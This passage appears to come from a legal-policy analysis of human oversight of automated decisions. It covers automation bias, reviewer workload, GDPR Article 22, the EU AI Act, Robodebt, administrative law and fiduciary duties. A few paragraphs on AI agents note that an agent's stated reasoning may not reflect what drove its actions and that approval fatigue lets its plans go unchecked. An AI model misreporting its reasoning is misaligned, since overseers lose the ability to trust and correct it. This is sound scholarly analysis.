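There is also a rival prediction, that fear of blame makes operators defer to the machine. Let *p* be the employee's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame she expects for accepting a wrong recommendation, and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. If she cares only about blame, she will override when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O*, or

p > O / (A + O)

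If wrongly overriding the software and wrongly following it bring equal blame, an employee will override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But if she follows the software, she can say that she followed procedure. Suppose this makes the blame for a mistaken override four times as heavy as the blame for a mistaken approval. She will then override only if she is more than 80% sure that the software is wrong, so she will approve a freeze that she thinks is 75% likely to be a mistake.

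Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence that fits this prediction. Bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this to mean that judges have less to lose from a mistake when they can share the blame with the algorithm. The study observed judges' decisions but did not measure their fear of blame, so this remains an interpretation. Judges also differed in how far they followed the recommendations, and these differences widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

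Deference of this kind can be useful. A judge who detains low-risk defendants because she fears a scandal may decide better once a recommendation protects her from blame. Fear of blame does not always produce deference, since the bail judges and hiring managers in the earlier studies often overrode their systems.

If the law tried to correct this by punishing acceptance of wrong outputs much more heavily than mistaken overrides, the formula implies that operators would override even when they thought the software was probably right. Ideally, the blame for each kind of mistake would be proportional to the harm it causes. Even then, the result would depend on how well the operator estimates *p*, and most of the bail judges estimated risk poorly.

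Research on remedies is still limited. According to the 2026 survey of reviews *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, the reviews generally recommend training, explanations or human involvement without bringing together evidence on whether these work. There are individual experiments, including one on "cognitive forcing functions", design features meant to make people think before they accept an AI system's answer.

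### How many decisions can one person review?

Managers use "span of control" for the number of people one supervisor can manage. There is also a limit to how many automated decisions one person can oversee. The bank's employee reviews forty accounts a day, so in eight hours without breaks she has twelve minutes for each. If the bank raises the number to 300, she has 96 seconds for each.

Whether that is enough depends on what she must check. The clinicians in Wang's study averaged 14.0 seconds per scan without AI help and 9.4 seconds with it, and were more accurate with the help. But all their evidence was on one screen. If checking a suspicious payment takes a six-minute phone call, the employee can properly review only 80 of the 300 proposals in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all of them would take 30 hours a day, or about four employees.

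The bank could instead tell her to check fewer cases more carefully. Suppose six of the 300 proposals are wrong, and she recognises 30% of errors in a 96-second review but 80% in a six-minute one. Suppose also that three of the six errors are among the 60 proposals the software marks as riskiest.

| How she spends the day | Errors she catches on average |
|---|---|
| All 300 proposals, 96 seconds each | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
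| A random 80, six minutes each | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.3 |
| The riskiest 60 and a random 20 of the rest, six minutes each | 3.25 × 0.8 = 2.6 |

The random 20 contain few errors on any given day, but reviewing them shows the bank what the risk ranking misses. Over 20 working days they would contain about five errors, of which she would find four. Without them, the bank would never learn that half of the errors lay outside the group it was checking. The drawback for the people affected is that 220 proposals a day take effect without any review. That may be acceptable for a one-hour delay to a payment, but it is harder to defend if the bank has promised every customer a human decision.

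AI agents make the problem worse by adding steps that someone could review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who must pursue their own task while supervising software that produces plans and actions faster than they can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers may formally oversee an agent but contribute little judgement, because they may treat its plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assume that code is correct if it passes tests.

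Mitchell and colleagues argue that this gets worse over time. Operators who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill they need to check it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Developers may also train later systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the software's mistakes. Their position paper relies on users' own reports and on research into earlier kinds of automation, and gives no figure for how many bad actions people approve.

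Most of the experiments above concern a single output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Newer systems also write fluent explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that these may increase automation bias, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions, so reading more of it will not necessarily improve a review.

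To improve approval, they want developers to interrupt the user at important moments and help her understand again what the software is doing. They also want deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use.

The advance rules that Baum and colleagues propose would instead reduce the number of approvals. If the AI agent refers back only the 5% of 300 actions about which it is least certain, the operator has 15 to consider and 32 minutes for each. An AI agent that is confidently wrong will not refer the action, so she still needs to check a random sample of the rest. Baum and colleagues identify four stages at which their arrangement can fail: the operator may write poor rules, the system may translate them badly, the AI agent may break them, or the later inspection may miss what happened. Different people control these stages, so distinguishing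 them makes it easier to decide who should answer for a failure.

### What a fair duty would look like

Many people cannot meet a duty to "remain alert" for eight hours, however severe the penalty. A fair duty would fall first on the deployer, which sets the workload and chooses the software. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank gives an employee 96 seconds for a six-minute check, anyone reviewing a mistake she had no time to find should ask why the bank set that limit before blaming her.

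The operator's own duty should cover what she controls: making the checks that time allows, recording her reasons honestly, and reporting when the workload makes proper review impossible. A single wrong approval is weak evidence that she breached this duty, since the clinicians in Wang's study sometimes followed wrong advice even after a clear warning. But if she approved 300 freezes without opening a file, automation bias does not excuse her.

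Proving that oversight works is difficult. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can understand high-risk systems, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, points out that a regulator can see whether a deployer appointed and trained someone but not whether that person could catch a mistake. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so deployers have time to gather better evidence.

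A bank could test how well an operator oversees an automated system by planting known errors in her queue, blocking them from taking effect and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them at 300 cases a day but few at 80, her workload is too high. If she misses most of them at either pace, she needs training, a different task or software that does not depend on her to find its mistakes. A bank that saw such results and changed nothing would have trouble arguing in court that its employee was a safeguard.

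## What does the law require of a human decision, and how does it limit discretion?

Several laws distinguish between an operator who judges a case and one who merely signs off the software's output. If the operator only signed it off, the organisation may have to treat the outcome as an automated decision and give the person affected extra protection. If the operator judged the case and works for a public body, administrative law limits what she may consider and how far she may defer to the software.

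### A decision or a signature?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A decision to freeze someone's bank account would probably qualify.

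An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, she has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A recital to the GDPR, which explains the law but is not binding by itself, gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a state might authorise.

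Human involvement before a decision may therefore take it outside Article 22, while human intervention afterwards is a safeguard the article requires. An organisation that wants to avoid the article has a reason to add a person before the decision and give them very little to do.

In guidance adopted in 2018, data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

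In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a less obvious way to avoid the article. The case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

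The German court that referred the case saw a gap in her protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision because it had supposedly not made one, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to deal with someone. According to *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, a summary by the law firm Noerr, the court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA's scoring was therefore lawful only if one of the three exceptions covered it. The German court doubted that national law provided an exception, because the German statute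 regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and agreement rates alone would be as poor a guide as override rates. Better evidence would be what the lending staff could see, how long they had to decide, and whether new facts from an applicant ever changed the outcome.

### The British version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the GDPR in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under Article 22A, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling,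 or using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

That factor would count against the bank if its fraud employee saw only a customer's risk score. It would count less if she also read the transactions and called the customer, because she would have other grounds for her decision.

The British test for meaningful human involvement is more explicit than the European one, but failing it has less serious consequences. In the EU, a significant decision without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. Unless the decision relies on sensitive data, the UK generally permits it if the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British bank whose reviewer is found not to be meaningfully involved may therefore still be free to automate the decision. Ministers can also make regulations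 on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a later government could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR focuses on the individual decision, while the EU AI Act focuses mainly on the system and the organisation around it. The Act's use of "operator" can mislead, because the term refers to companies such as providers, importers and deployers. The Act calls the people who operate the system the "natural persons" to whom the deployer assigns oversight.

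Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes made in July 2026. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and the provider who develops the system has to meet it first:

- Paragraph 1 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use.
- Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
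- Paragraph 3 makes the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.
- Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt.
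- Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, where a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

A system could act on its own, without a person approving every output, and still comply with these requirements if someone could supervise and interrupt it effectively.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep certain logs, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform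 the provider or distributor and the regulator. Beyond this, the deployer may organise its staff as it likes.

These duties fall on organisations. The Act does not make the individual overseer liable for missing an error, and Article 26 gives her no express right to refuse work if her employer does not allow her enough time for it. But an employer who ignored her complaint about this would find it hard to argue that she had the "necessary support".

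| Law | What it asks about the human | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Did someone contribute real judgement to this decision? | The decision needs one of three exceptions |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Did someone have a meaningful part in taking this decision? | Safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| AI Act Article 14 | Can someone understand, override and stop this system? | The provider's system does not comply |
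| AI Act Article 26 | Did the deployer choose and support competent overseers? | The deployer is in breach |

An organisation can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a reviewer can override the software but never reads a file, the organisation may formally satisfy Article 14 while its decisions still count as solely automated under the GDPR. It can also pass the GDPR test but fail Article 14, if the reviewer examines every case carefully but cannot stop a malfunctioning system.

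The bank's fraud reviewer may fall outside the AI Act's oversight rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers software that assesses creditworthiness, except software used to detect financial fraud. It also covers software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

Even for a listed use, a provider can argue under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* describes four grounds, including that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Another ground covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review". None of the grounds applies if the system profiles people, as most tools that score individuals do.

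According to Bauer, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes clear that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* adds that a system may stay in the class if decision-makers systematically rely on its scores or flags, even where a human formally adopts the result. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although it concerns a different question.

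The guidelines are only persuasive, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that a final version is promised by the end of the year. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements.

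### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III (which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as machinery or medical devices.

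According to the European Commission, the Act generally applies to systems already on the market before the cut-off date only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Someone whose benefits depend on an old, unchanged system may therefore have to wait until 2030 for protection under Articles 14 and 26, although the GDPR already applies.

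Technical standards are also late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standard on human oversight was still a working draft early in 2026, with completion planned for the last quarter. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Until one exists, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively overseen" means.

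Human oversight is harder for AI agents, which carry out several steps without asking for approval. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. No court has tested this interpretation, but it fits the text of Article 14, since an overseer can hardly detect unexpected performance without knowing what to expect.

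A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Suppose a benefits agency takes a general-purpose assistant not offered for high-risk use and instructs it to find suspected fraud. This changes the system's intended purpose, so the agency may become its provider under Article 25. The agency would then have to design effective oversight as well as staff it.

### When nobody made up their mind

The absence of a real human decision can hurt the person affected, although in European data protection law it usually helps them. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian case from 2018, Mr Pintarich owed income tax and a large interest charge. He received a letter from the tax office stating that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

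An official had entered details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer had produced the text. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because no official had reached the conclusion that the letter expressed. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it.

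The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the traditional idea of a decision had to adapt because automated systems increasingly produce outcomes without prior human deliberation. On his approach, a person who receives what looks like an official decision should not have to investigate how the office wrote it.

The majority's rule protects public funds from clerical errors, and it would be odd if a software fault could cancel any tax debt. But it leaves the recipient with a risk that only the agency can control. It could also encourage agencies to stand by automated letters that suit them and disown the rest. Legislation can prevent this. Australia's social security law, for example, allows officials to arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the responsible official's own.

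### Limits on public discretion

Once an official decides, courts in England, Australia and similar legal systems apply limits that judges developed long before computers. The details differ between countries and statutes, but the limits apply easily to an official who works with software.

Officials may use a power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. In *Padfield* (1968), the House of Lords held that a British minister could not refuse to refer a complaint from milk producers for reasons that frustrated the policy of the Act that gave him the power. A benefits officer who may suspend payments to prevent fraud cannot suspend them to meet a savings target, even if the software makes it easy to find plausible cases of fraud.

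The decision-maker must take account of the considerations that the law makes relevant and ignore irrelevant ones. Relying on a risk score can make it harder to do either, because the score may leave out a medical letter that nobody entered as data, and it may give weight to a postcode that has no proper bearing on the claim.

An official also may not follow a policy so rigidly that she stops exercising her discretion. The leading English case, *British Oxygen* (1971), concerned the kind of threshold that software routinely applies. A ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost just under £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy, or even something close to a rule, as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something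 new to say.

An agency may therefore tell its staff to follow the software normally, but it may not tell them to follow it in every case unless legislation has removed their discretion. The law requires someone to consider an unusual argument when one is raised, and an agency can train its staff to recognise such arguments. The law does not require frequent overrides, which fits reasonably well with the research in which most bail judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm.

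A separate rule bars decision-makers from handing the decision to someone whom the legislature did not choose. Officials may normally decide on a minister's behalf, since no minister could handle every case personally. In *Lavender* (1970), however, a planning minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract gravel from certain farmland unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the resulting refusal because the planning minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who suspends benefits whenever a fraud score is high has a similar problem, because the score in effect determines the outcome.

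Neither English nor Australian common law imposes a general duty to give reasons for decisions, but statutes often require reasons, and English courts have frequently required them as a matter of fairness. Where a duty exists, "the system identified a high risk" will seldom be enough, because it gives the claimant nothing she could dispute.

A court can review whether an official respected these limits, but it does not usually ask whether she reached the best answer. If she broke the law, the court will typically set the decision aside and send it back, and she may then reach the same result lawfully. Someone who wants a fresh judgement on the facts generally needs a right of appeal to a tribunal.

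### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and broke several of these limits on a large scale. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging his earnings over the year gives him an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$100 a fortnight and bills him A$1,300, although he owes nothing.

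The agency asked people to explain such differences. If they did not reply, or could no longer find old payslips, it often treated the average as proof. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one of these debts, Deanna Amato's, was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the money. A judge later recorded that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

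Courts and tribunals had been available throughout. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard first appeals rejected debts based on averaging. The agency did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the agency kept sending similar demands to other people. Unless someone obtains a binding judgment or the agency changes its practice, legal review corrects a mistake one case at a time, while the software repeats it in every case it processes.

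The scheme also shows a limit of laws aimed at artificial intelligence. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and the European Commission stresses that much automated decision-making falls outside this definition. A program that divides annual income by 26 would probably fall outside it too. Article 22 of the GDPR and the public-law limits do not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

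### Rules, standards and bounded discretion

Lawmakers who want to control how people use automated systems can choose between several techniques.

A fixed rule sets out in advance what an official must do. Under Article 26(8) of the AI Act, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's register. Officials need no judgement to apply this rule, and a regulator can check compliance in minutes. But the rule does not stop an authority from using a registered system that works badly.

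Under an open standard, such as the British requirement of "meaningful human involvement", whoever applies the standard decides what complies. The British requirement can cover a new form of sham review that nobody thought of in 2025, but a bank cannot be sure in advance whether two minutes per file will satisfy it.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules suit situations that arise often. Suppose a detailed rule for reviewing benefit claims costs £1 million more to work out than a standard, but saves £20 of staff time on each claim. It pays for itself after 50,000 claims. Automated systems easily reach such numbers, which helps explain why agencies are drawn to rules. But the calculation leaves out the cost of errors. A precise rule can still be wrong, as the Australian averaging formula was, and this one would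 be applied to 50,000 people.

Bounded discretion combines the two. The operator uses her judgement, but only below a certain threshold, with a second person's agreement or until a certain event occurs. These limits are the legal counterpart of the caps that economists recommend for a biased agent. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification is an example. Each reviewer judges whether two faces match, but neither can authorise action alone. Under EU or national law, the check can be waived as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, so it may be missing in some of the most serious uses.

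A second reviewer helps most when her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 out of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only about one of the 100. But suppose eight of the false matches look so convincing that anybody would confirm them, and each reviewer confirms two of the remaining 92 at random. Both would then confirm about eight, so the second reviewer would catch only about two of the first reviewer's 10 mistakes. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) is therefore important, although putting the reviewers in separate rooms will not help if both see the same misleading pair of photographs.

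The deployer's duty to suspend a dangerous system also limits its discretion. It may decide how to run the system until it has reason to believe that there is a risk, and then it must stop. Article 14 gives the overseer the ability to stop the system, but Article 26 places the duty to suspend use on the deployer that employs her. If she stops the system and her manager restarts it, the deployer is accountable for that choice. A sensible deployer would state in writing when she must stop the system and who may restart it.

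Limits can apply to the software too. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. For example, a payment system could enforce a spending limit on an AI agent.

### A benefits officer accepts a fraud flag

Suppose a housing-benefit agency in an EU country uses software trained on past fraud cases. The software gives a claimant a score of 91 out of 100 for having an undeclared partner, mainly because a man receives post at her address. The officer has three minutes for the case. He sees the score but no explanation, and clicks "suspend" without opening a letter in her file that explains the man is her live-in carer.

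The official probably made no decision of his own under the GDPR, because he considered only the score, even though he had the formal power to refuse. The suspension affects the claimant's legal entitlement, so the agency must show that legislation authorises it to automate such decisions and gives her suitable safeguards. In the UK, the lack of meaningful human involvement would entitle her to make representations and obtain human intervention. If a separate company had calculated the score, SCHUFA suggests that the company might itself have made an automated decision.

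The software is probably high-risk under the AI Act because a public authority uses it to withdraw benefits. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a regulator could also ask whether the provider designed the screen so that the human operator could interpret a score of 91, and whether the agency gave him adequate training and support. Giving him three minutes and no explanation of the score would count against both the provider and the agency.

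Now suppose the agency gives him half an hour, and he reads the whole file before suspending the payments. The decision is his, and public law determines whether it is lawful. If he phones the claimant and disbelieves her account for sensible reasons, his decision may be lawful even if he is wrong. If he ignores the letter because the software did not use it, he has failed to consider something relevant. If he believes the letter but suspends the payments because his manager requires suspension for every score above 90, the agency has unlawfully fettered his discretion, unless legislation makes suspension automatic.

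The claimant could ask a court to set aside an unlawful suspension, but she would usually do better to appeal to a tribunal that can decide for itself whether the man is her carer. She also needs to be told why the officer acted in terms she can answer, such as "Undeclared partner suspected because a man receives post at your address", rather than a score of 91.

The agency gave the officer more time, which improved his decision and also took it outside Article 22. The claimant lost the safeguards for automated decisions, but public law still protects her. If a private bank gave its fraud reviewer more time, the reviewer's decisions would also fall outside Article 22. The bank's customers generally cannot invoke the public-law limits, so they would have to rely on their contracts, banking regulation or the rest of data protection law.

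### Can a human make a bad system look acceptable?

All these laws give organisations a reason to put a person into the process, and some scholars think this does harm. The best-known critic is Ben Green, who published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* in 2022. Chiodo and colleagues describe the three approaches he found in such policies: restricting decisions that are solely automated, emphasising human discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the protection these policies promise, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate while shielding vendors and agencies from accountability.

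Jones (2015) made a related criticism in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, which examined five legal responses to automation, including American rules on railway safety and automated telephone calls, and Europe's right to a human decision. In each, lawmakers tried to protect some value by inserting or removing a person. Jones found that this tended to backfire because lawmakers considered what the machine could do but neglected how people and machines depend on each other.

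Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", the mistake of assuming that adding a person to an automated system combines the strengths of both. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Regulators fall into the trap when they add a person to handle unusual circumstances that the software cannot understand. A tired official with a risk score and three minutes to decide does not combine the strengths of both, and the pair can have problems that neither would have alone, such as deference to the score or confusion about who is checking what.

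Michigan illustrates the objection, because it promised human review even though its reviewers had a high error rate. Robodebt also supports it. An official who checked the arithmetic on every demand would have found the averages correct, but the demands would still have been unlawful because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Even so, removing people from Robodebt also caused harm. Before automation, the agency investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year; at the scheme's height, it sent about that many notices a week. Staff who had to examine every case would at least have limited the number of wrong debts, and some might have noticed a pattern. A weak human check can be better than none if the agency would use the system anyway. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of a human check persuades a legislature to permit a system it would otherwise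 have rejected.

He proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its choice publicly and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Crootof and colleagues, who take no common position on whether machines or people should decide, want law to regulate software, staff and organisation together. They look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already consider how people and equipment work together. Jones proposes seven principles for automation, including risk assessment, error correction and a periodic comparison of which tasks suit people and which suit machines.

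The AI Act regulates accuracy, data and risk management as well as human oversight. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their oversight measures and what they will do if the risks materialise, but the article does not require them to show by experiment that their staff can catch mistakes. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so the overseer may have to deal with the problems that engineers could not solve.

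Testing the whole arrangement would at least show what the person contributes. Suppose 10% of an agency's fraud accusations are wrong when the software acts alone, 12% when officers work without it and 8% when they work together. The officers reduce errors, so removing them would be a mistake. But if the agency makes 20,000 accusations a year, it still wrongly accuses 1,600 people. A legislature has to decide whether that is tolerable and what the agency owes those people, and an officer's review of every file doesn't settle either question.

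## What do fiduciary duties ask of someone who controls an automated system?

Public law limits what officials may do, but a private operator can owe a stricter duty if she has agreed to act for somebody else. As a fiduciary, she must serve that person's interests loyally and put her own aside. A fund manager who can override a trading program usually owes this duty to the fund, but a bank's fraud reviewer usually doesn't owe it to the customers whose accounts she freezes.

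### Who counts as a fiduciary

Some roles carry fiduciary duties automatically, including trustee, company director, business partner and solicitor. For everyone else, a court looks at what responsibilities the person took on. Under the English test in the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), someone becomes a fiduciary by taking responsibility for another person's property or affairs when she knows, or ought to know, that that person will expect her loyalty. She need not have thought about the law, because the court judges her words and conduct objectively.

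The court quoted an Australian judge, Anthony Mason, who in 1984 described a fiduciary as someone who undertakes to act for another person and gains a discretion that affects that person's interests. That person is then vulnerable if the fiduciary abuses the discretion. The Supreme Court rejected vulnerability as the test for a fiduciary duty and said that it typically follows from the undertaking. Automated systems often affect vulnerable people, but their vulnerability creates no fiduciary duty without an undertaking.

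The claimants in *Hopcraft* had bought cars on credit and argued that the dealers who arranged their loans owed them loyalty and had taken secret commissions from the lenders. The court disagreed, because each dealer was clearly trying to sell a car, and offering to find a suitable loan was not a promise to set aside its own interests. One buyer, Mr Johnson, still won under consumer credit law. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), his dealer's commission was 55% of the total he paid for credit, and the paperwork hid the dealer's commercial tie to the lender.

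The court compared the dealer to a waiter who recommends a wine on the restaurant's behalf. The fraud reviewer is in much the same position, because she works for the bank and has made no promises to its customers.

| Operator | Whom the operator must serve loyally | What others affected can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee who invests through software | The beneficiaries | Contract and general law |
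| Investment adviser who runs a trading program | The clients | Market regulation |
| Director who approves a system | The company | Contract, negligence and statute |
| Bank's fraud reviewer | The bank, to the extent her role requires | Contract, data protection and banking rules |
| Benefits officer | The agency, to the extent the role requires | Public law and appeals |

*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the American law firm ZwillGen, cites ERISA, the US statute on workplace benefit plans. Under ERISA, a service provider becomes a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretionary control over a plan's assets. A person who can hold back a pension plan's trades might therefore be a fiduciary even if her contract calls her a technician.

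Employees owe their employer good faith, but in English law an ordinary employee is a fiduciary only for the parts of the job that require undivided loyalty. In *University of Nottingham v Fishel* (2000), the scientific director of a fertility clinic broke his contract by doing paid work abroad without permission, but the university had lost nothing and could not claim his fees. He had also sent the clinic's junior staff to work abroad and profited from their work. Because he controlled their time on the university's behalf, he had to hand over that profit. An operator with power over an employer's system could likewise have to hand over any money she made by using that power for herself.

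### Loyalty and care

Lawyers still cite *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), reproduced on Casemine, for the strictness of fiduciary duties. A trustee held a lease of a market's profits for a child. When the lease was about to expire, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor found no fraud but still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits. He accepted that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease.

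Modern English law expresses the duty as two prohibitions. A fiduciary must not put herself where her interests may conflict with her principal's, and she must not profit from her position. The principal can release her from either prohibition by giving informed consent.

Carelessness alone breaches neither duty. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor acted for both a couple buying a house and the lender advancing them £59,000. He told the lender that the couple were not borrowing elsewhere, having forgotten or failed to notice that £3,350 of an old debt would become a second charge on the house. The couple defaulted and the lender lost money on the sale. It sued for breach of trust as well as negligence, hoping to recover its whole loss without showing that it would have refused the loan had it known about the debt. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitor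 had been negligent but not disloyal, so the lender had to prove what loss his mistake had caused. In a later case summarised by Estates Gazette, a court applied this distinction and required the client to prove that the solicitor had intentionally withheld information, but not to prove bad faith.

Most of the oversight failures that psychologists study are failures of care rather than loyalty. A fund manager who accepts a bad trade because she trusts the software too much may be negligent, but she has not been disloyal. If she accepts the trade because it raises her bonus, she has a conflict of interest, even though the software proposed it.

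American investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, explained its view of these duties in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). According to a memo by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, care includes learning enough about the client to give suitable advice, seeking the best terms when carrying out trades, and monitoring over the course of the relationship. Loyalty means that the adviser may not place its own interests ahead of the client's. The SEC's interpretation also covers "robo-advisers", firms that give advice mainly through software. An adviser can be liable even if it meant no harm and the client lost no money, according to the broker Interactive Brokers' guide to the same rules, *Spotlight Investment Advisers Act of 1940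 Fiduciary Duty*.

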